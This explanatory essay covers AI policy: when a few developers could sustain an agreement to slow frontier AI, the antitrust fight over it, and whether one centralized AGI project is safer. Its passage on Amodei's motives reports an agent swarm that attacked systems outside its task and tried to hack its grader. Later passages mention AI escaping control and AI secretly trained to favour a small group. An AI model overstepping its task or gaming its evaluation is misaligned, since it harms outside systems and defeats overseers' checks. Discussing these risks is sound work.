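Two firms can keep an agreement to split profits equally if they value a dollar next period at 50 cents or more today. Four firms must value it at 75 cents or more, and ten at 90, because a firm with a smaller share gains more by breaking the agreement and taking all the profit. This is the basic reason to expect that a few developers could agree to slow down when many could not.

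The formula applies when the other firms notice cheating after one period. If it takes them T periods, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/n, and the firms have to be more patient.

| Number of firms | Smallest δ if rivals notice after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

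Two firms that take six periods to detect cheating need almost as much patience to sustain an agreement as ten firms that detect it immediately. Secrecy can therefore cancel most of the advantage of having few firms. Everyone can see a price cut, but a developer can train a better model and use it internally for months before rivals find out.

Unequal firms also find it harder to agree. A firm with a share s of the profit needs a discount factor δ of at least 1 − s, so whether the agreement holds depends on the smallest firm. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the smallest needs a δ of at least 0.9, the same as each firm would need if there were ten equal firms. This calculation overstates the problem a little, because a small developer probably lacks the chips to serve every customer it could win.

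In the model, firms earn nothing once the agreement fails, which is a harsh punishment. Real AI companies would go back to racing, which has been very good for the leaders' revenue. If each of three firms still earned 0.2 per period after a breakdown, they would need a δ of 0.83 instead of 0.67. Fear of catastrophe would make the agreement easier to sustain. If the danger made racing worth −0.2 per period to each firm, they would need a δ of only 0.56. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if executives believe their warnings about the danger.

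A cheater may also never be punished if one developer soon builds AI that improves itself too quickly for the others to catch up. Suppose a firm values next period's dollar at 95 cents but thinks there is a 25 percent chance in each period that the race will end. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71, which is enough to sustain an agreement among three firms but not four.

Firms outside the agreement reduce what its members earn by keeping it. Suppose outsiders take a quarter of the total profit, leaving the rest to three members, and a member that cheats could capture all of the profit, including the outsiders' share. Each member then earns 0.25 by keeping the agreement, the same as in a four-firm agreement with no outsiders, and needs a δ of at least 0.75 to keep it. If outsiders take 40 percent, the minimum rises to 0.8.

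### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the danger of AI. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build new AI systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader scoring its work.

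Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Today's models are useful for this research, and he thinks an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

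He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies wouldn't have to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
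2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to check that everyone complies.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between companies. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety legally. Governments would only need to permit the conversations, not take part in them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

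### How the other companies responded

Elon Musk of xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) replied within about an hour that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, and that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

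David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. The dare was partly fair, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals but lets any company decide by itself to release a model later. In the cartel model, however, a developer that slows down alone loses customers and gets nothing in return unless its rivals follow, so a company might refuse to go first.

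On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. So the three companies had begun talking without an exemption, before any of their leaders publicly endorsed a slowdown.

### Embedded evaluators

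Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is the most concrete part of the plan. The evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and they may publish what they find. Their job is to check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

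Amodei considers placing evaluators inside the companies the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and the cartel model supports his view. If evaluators inside three companies could cut the time it takes to detect cheating from six periods to one, the patience the companies need to sustain an agreement would fall from 0.93 to 0.67. That would help an agreement more than reducing the number of companies from three to two while detection still took six periods.

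The benefit depends on what evaluators can tell the outside world. For example, Anthropic's rivals could hardly have used METR's October report to check Anthropic's pace, because the company had removed much of the evidence. Letting evaluators tell one company how fast another was going would create a legal problem, since antitrust enforcers have long worried about rivals exchanging information through a third party. Evaluators could instead report to a government agency, which could say publicly whether each company was keeping its commitments without revealing how its models work.

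### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They want a jury trial, an order to stop the conduct, and damages of three times the consumers' losses.

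Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about earlier talks as confirmation. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it does not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. It also argues that the companies must have known they needed permission because they requested a waiver, and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

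If courts accepted that last argument, companies would have a good reason not to ask the government before talking to each other. They would also have a reason to say less in public about safety, so outsiders would know less about their plans.

The consumers' case has two weak points. First, they have to prove an agreement. Several executives said on the same day that slowing down is a good idea, but that is weaker evidence than a shared schedule would be. The talks that Lehane described could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. Second, the consumers have to show that they lost money, and they can't have lost any from a slowdown that hasn't happened. If progress did slow, the loss would be easy to explain, because the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling about 71 percent a year. If the same fall took two years, work that costs $100 today would cost $54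 in a year instead of $29.

The case may take years, as the government's suit against IBM did.

### The requests for an exemption

Some people were trying to change the law before Amodei's essay. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security risks. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The exemption had not become law when the consumers sued, and they stressed in their complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption.

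The Trump administration reacted badly to the idea. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while they lobby for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar response to companies that approached Congress and federal regulators. In business slang, a moat is a lasting barrier to competitors.

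Law360 describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for conversations. Such a waiver might let companies compare safety tests or warn each other about a dangerous training method. An exemption for a slowdown would let them decide together when customers get better products, which is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

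Europe offers even less room for such an agreement. The European Union stopped granting exemptions to individual agreements in 2004, and since then it has written informal protection for standards agreed between competitors only where they concern sustainability. Constantin points out that a company seeking advance clearance would have no EU body to apply to.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

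Several critics think the proposal mainly benefits the companies making it. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse but still supports going ahead with safety talks under a different structure.

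The critics have a point that leading developers may have a commercial incentive to slow down together. Newer models from rivals now take most of a leading model's customers within months. If every leader released new models half as often, each model would probably earn money for longer and each company would need to spend less to keep up. Amodei himself cites the ability to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as a benefit.

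But if only the leaders slowed down, smaller and foreign developers could keep going at full speed and take their customers. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if the rules also held back newcomers, as a slow licensing system would. So Ferguson's complaint about asking for an exemption and regulations together is stronger than the complaint about the exemption alone. One test of any proposal is whether a newcomer with a safe model could still overtake the leaders.

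### What antitrust experts recommend

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and that the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. It doesn't say how many experts replied, so the results are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

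Those who opposed an exemption thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from agreements meant only to limit competition. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. A third preferred regulating AI directly, because the major developers had already shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public. At least one was open to an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

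Several experts favoured business review letters. To get one, a company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A letter could cover a specific arrangement, such as sharing safety test results, and the agency could withdraw the letter if the arrangement changed. One expert asked for prompt answers, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the requests well. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

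A limit on pace would be harder to approve than joint testing. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Developers who defended a slowdown by saying that competition produces unsafe AI would be making a very similar argument. They might do better if they could show that safer models are a better product for customers, since competition law recognises that benefit.

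### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump published the text on Truth Social. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for.

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
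- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The accord creates no new legal requirements. It says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

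None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. They resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, although a periodic audit can be much weaker than an evaluator who works inside the company. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

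The accord makes it politically harder for the administration to object when the companies meet to discuss safety standards, because the president asked them to. But a president's approval doesn't exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The companies' lawyers will probably allow meetings about testing and forbid any discussion of release dates.

The companies' other news that day shows how much they would give up by slowing down. OpenAI launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

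### Has anything slowed down?

Measurements of public models don't show a slowdown so far. The time horizons METR measures were still growing faster in November than in 2025. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of that model's faults. Altman also postponed OpenAI's IPO, saying the company had too much safety work to do. The delay may reduce pressure from investors, but it doesn't limit training.

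A slowdown could already have begun without showing up in these measurements. Models released in November were probably well into development when Amodei published his essay, so any change in training would mostly affect models released in 2027. Developers now say little about their training runs, so embedded evaluators are among the few outsiders who could tell whether a company had slowed.

Amodei's own proposals have moved from agreements towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, and he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On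 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes OpenAI as another company that wants to pace the frontier, but on 2 December he was still asking which concrete steps companies had to take and which they were taking.

A law would solve several of the problems with a private agreement. A company that broke the law would face a regulator as well as its rivals, and no company would have to slow down first and trust the others to follow. Companies also wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey a legal limit. But Congress would have to choose the limit, and officials know much less than the companies about how fast models are improving.

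### What small numbers made possible

The small number of leading developers clearly helped them get started. Three companies could hold private talks for weeks, and four chief executives could take a public position in a day. Forty companies would have needed an industry association and probably months of negotiation to do the same. Trump could also fit the leaders around one table because there were so few, though he included Meta and Nvidia as well.

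However, the companies could all publicly support a slowdown without losing any customers. The cartel model becomes hard when a company has to hold back a better AI model and trust its rivals to do the same, and nothing the companies have announced together requires that yet.

Having few companies makes a slowdown agreement more likely to work, but it also makes the agreement look worse to a court. Four leading developers could do much harm by agreeing to go slowly, whereas customers of four small developers in a crowded industry would go elsewhere. The leaders' market power makes the consumers' lawsuit plausible.

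Developers may be able to slow down together without making an agreement that violates antitrust law. Courts generally don't punish companies for watching their rivals and independently deciding to act alike. If each developer published its training plans and let evaluators confirm them, a company could slow down alone, see whether the others followed, and speed up again if they didn't. This works only with a few companies, because a developer can't closely follow thirty rivals. The first company to slow down would still be taking a risk, and a judge might decide that publishing the plans was itself part of an agreement.

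### How much time the lead over China allows

Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. Suppose the leaders halve their pace and a Chinese developer three months behind keeps going at full speed. It catches up after six months, when the leaders have made three months' worth of progress. The slowdown has gained them three months, the size of their lead. Halving the pace again would gain no more time, because the Chinese developer would catch up sooner.

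Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which is far more than the present lead of about three months and more than even the nine months that tighter controls might bring. The leaders may be able to slow down for longer than these leads suggest, because their unreleased models are ahead of the ones they sell, and followers who learn from their products would probably slow down somewhat too. But a company deciding whether to keep an agreement would have to bet on having that extra time.

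This is why he wants agreements with China as well as controls on the chips it can buy. He thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models for such risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. Limiting how fast AI improves itself would be harder still, although he argues that each side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

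Only the speed limit would give developers much more time, but it is also the hardest to verify, because training runs inside a rival's data centre are harder to count than missiles. At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration had already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't commit either government to slow down.

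## Would a single frontier AI project be safer or riskier?

If rival companies can't agree to slow down, governments could merge their frontier work into one project and set its pace. A single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers and leave fewer chances for someone to build a dangerous system. But it would give very few people enormous power and could push China to go faster. Two researchers who compared the options in detail concluded, with little confidence, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

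### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at essentially all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might try this without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies to that work. If the project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the courts would allow this use of the Act without a new law is disputed.

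The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for public ownership of AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explains that he doesn't want to bail out their present owners.

The Manhattan Project may be a poor model for a single frontier AI project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Very little work on an atomic bomb was under way in America before the government paid for it, so the Manhattan Project clearly sped up development, whereas a national AI project would have to absorb several companies that already spend billions.

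### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance. He describes how a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies would grow in five phases.

1. The members agree on funding, partners and sites, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
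2. They train one frontier model as a pilot, with strict testing and security.
3. If the pilot works, they pay for a larger cluster and a larger model, and decide again every year or two.
4. Other frontier projects join, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership.
5. The partnership becomes a place where rivals such as China can check what its members are doing.

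His example is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access to the technology. Washington would make the decisions, and allies could complain or leave. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield ranked three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | US national project | Allied partnership |
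|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one person's judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. Part of his case for the partnership is that secrets are harder to keep among many participants. The US government hid some of the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even the vice president, but it would struggle to hide a large training run from a dozen allies helping to pay for it. China would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise.

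### An international project like Intelsat

Intelsat ran the first global satellite communications network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, explains that the United States could have built the network alone. It chose a joint system because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and expected AT&T to build a private monopoly otherwise.

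Under Intelsat's first agreement, in 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so Washington needed some European support. For some decisions, however, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Intelsat covered every continent by 1969.

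The philosopher William MacAskill adapts this plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would have nine founding members, including the countries that make essential chip equipment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

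To stop the United States from taking over, every founder's leaders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and give each founder one piece of every model, so that nobody could use a model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches.

His plan would not slow AI at first. He wants the project to do training runs three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, so that it gains a long enough lead to pause later. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the note, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial pressure is more likely to make AI safe.

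### Racing at home and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated 2025) compares one Western project with several, considering racing, concentration of power and protection against theft.

Most race models predict that developers take more care when they have fewer rivals, and a single Western project would have no Western rivals. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Rivals also have reasons to inspect each other's systems and publish safety research, and a merger would remove those reasons.

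A single project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Pooling the West's chips should lengthen its lead, which would allow a longer pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by trying harder to slow the United States, for example by blockading Taiwan.

Suppose three equal Western developers merge while Chinese developers are three months behind and moving at the same pace. At the rate in Gan's race model, tripling compute would make research about 70 percent faster. After a year, the merged project would have made as much progress as 20 months at the old pace would have produced, and its lead would have grown to about 11 months.

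If China also merged its developers and sped up by the same amount, the lead would instead shrink to less than two months, because both sides would make the same progress in less time. If bureaucracy slowed the merged project by 40 percent, the whole gain from pooling would disappear.

A long lead also helps only if the project uses it to stop when development becomes dangerous. A government that created the project to beat China would find that politically hard, even if it was far ahead.

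### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, it would have more resources than any developer has now, and few outsiders would know enough to expose its mistakes or abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public. Other people and countries might then fall far behind whoever controlled the project.

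The project would probably also be very close to the government, because there is only one president to deal with it. That would make a coup easier. A small group might train the AI to secretly favour the group's interests, and fewer independent experts would be able to detect this.

The government could limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and by forbidding it from lobbying or buying media companies. But without rivals to force it to sell its models, the project would do so only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop the project from ignoring its limits once it was powerful enough.

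### Protecting models from theft

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, and attempts to spy on it might start earlier.

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 30 percent chance of stealing the model of a single well-guarded project. If it split its efforts between three projects and had a 15 percent chance at each, it would have a 39 percent chance of stealing at least one model. The single project looks safer. But if its importance led the agency to try much harder, raising the chance of theft to 45 percent, the single project would be riskier.

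China is probably the most capable of stealing models and would have the strongest reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger would do more to keep models from weaker groups than from China.

Better security would also slow the work. Belfield says protection against a hostile state could require measures such as citizenship rules for staff, checks on their finances and private lives, and small windowless rooms without personal phones. Many AI researchers would probably refuse to work that way.

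### Probably bad, but by how much?

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. They stress that they could easily be wrong. They would change their minds if evidence showed that governments can't protect several projects from theft, can't control racing between them by regulation, or that China would not speed up much in response to centralisation. A design for a single project whose limits would hold could also change their minds.

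Their answer also depends on which danger is larger. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people working on the problem estimate. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent might accept a great deal of concentrated power to reduce that risk.

They don't think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, two projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. They also think a well-designed version of either arrangement would be much better than a badly designed version of the other, so design matters more than the number of projects.

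### More projects, more chances of disaster

People who favour one project can reply that adding projects makes it more likely that at least one developer is careless and at least one system is dangerous. A single dangerous system may be enough for a catastrophe, even if every other project builds a safe one.

If every project has a 10 percent chance of building a dangerous system, and the chances are independent, one project gives a 10 percent risk. Five give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. But the risks are not fully independent, since developers use similar methods and hire from each other. Suppose a fault common to all of them occurs with probability c, and each project also has a separate risk q. The chance that at least one of n projects builds a dangerous system is

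1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the table, each project's total risk is always 10 percent, and only the size of the common fault changes.

| Projects | No common fault | Common fault, 5% | Common fault, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 19% |

If all the risk came from a common fault, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. Today's developers probably fall somewhere between that case and one where their risks are independent. They share many methods, but the wide differences in Gray Swan's cheating tests suggest that their models don't all fail together.

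Extra projects add more risk when all projects face the same unknown level of difficulty than when they all share the same fault. Suppose nobody knows whether AI is easy or hard to make safe, and both are equally likely. Each project has a 2 percent risk of producing a dangerous system if safety is easy and an 18 percent risk if it is hard. That averages 10 percent per project, but if five projects otherwise fail independently, the chance that at least one produces a dangerous system is 36 percent.

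A Western merger would also leave Chinese projects running. If three of the five projects were Western and two were Chinese, merging the Western ones would leave three projects, and the independent risk would fall from 41 percent to 27 percent, rather than to the 10 percent for a single project. This assumes the merged project would be no more careless than the companies it replaced, which is doubtful if its purpose was to win a race.

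The calculation also assumes that safe systems do nothing to stop a dangerous one. With five independent projects, the chance that all five build dangerous systems is only 0.001 percent. The safe ones might help people find and repair weaknesses, or prove to other developers that a safe method works. If one project carries a 10 percent risk and five carry 41 percent, the five are safer only if the safe systems prevent a catastrophe at least three quarters of the time. That is plausible for computer break-ins, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, but much less plausible for an engineered disease, which may be far easier to spread than to protect everyone from.

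### Would bureaucracy make it safer?

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a slow government project. Companies now improve their models faster than researchers can study them, and procurement rules and security clearances might slow development enough for safety research to catch up.

But bureaucracy would slow safety research too, and the lead over China would still limit how much time the delays could gain. A project could choose its pace better by deciding not to train larger models until the current ones passed agreed tests.

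### Resilience through many developers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue nearly the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that keeping powerful AI in few hands creates single points of failure. When many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Controls that rely on keeping a model exclusive also fail badly if someone steals it or a safety method stops working. And if only a few organisations can build advanced models, only their staff can study them closely.

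They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit and recover from harm. This includes protecting power grids and other important systems, giving defenders good AI and encouraging competition. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would defeat a policy based on keeping them scarce.

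Suppose each AI system has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious flaw this year. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone is affected. If five systems each have a fifth of the users, the chance of at least one flaw rises to 41 percent, but the chance that everyone is affected falls to 0.001 percent. On average, a tenth of users are affected either way. Five systems are safer if hospitals and banks can switch to a working one, but riskier if a single flawed system can harm people who never used it.

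The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of harm is at issue. Faulty advice and service failures mostly hurt the people who depend on a system, so having a variety of systems limits these harms. A system that escapes control or helps cause a pandemic can hurt everyone, so the number of developers who could build one matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging competition and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend encouraging both cautiously, and say policymakers should be ready to change course.

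They also reject probabilities like the 10 percent above, because there are no comparable past events to estimate them from. That is a fair objection to any particular number, but having more independent projects raises the chance of at least one failure whatever the true probability is, unless it is 0 or 100 percent.

### When the government owns the developer

The Bell System withheld information from its regulator, but at least the regulator was separate from the company. In a national project, the same government would build the AI, decide whether it was safe and punish any failure. Admitting a danger would embarrass the officials responsible and might let a foreign rival catch up.

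Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, raises a more extreme problem. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to control what happened everywhere. A government could seize a private company before that point, but no higher authority could step in if the government itself ran the project. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a government project to a private one, because voters have some control over a democratic government but none over a company's owners. They want several democracies to share control, so that the others could object if one became authoritarian.

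Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a national project safer, without saying whether one is a good idea. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a new training run. One team would estimate the risks, and a separate team would manage them. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to record and resolve each objection. It would also need a fast route for warnings. The US intelligence agencies built one for urgent threats in 1959, and within a year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

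These rules would help with honest mistakes, but less against a president who wants to ignore them. Such a president might pressure or replace the board's members, and secrecy could keep Congress and the public from noticing. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics in which the United States wrongly believed it had fallen behind in bombers and missiles. A secret project would also be harder for outsiders to forecast.

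Governments could also centralise only part of the work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The public would have a choice of suppliers, and the riskiest training would happen in one place. But every supplier would start from the same model, so a flaw in it could reach all their customers. Governments could instead keep several developers and require each to get a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable model. That would preserve independent teams and methods, but the body would need enough expertise to judge their work and enough independence to refuse.
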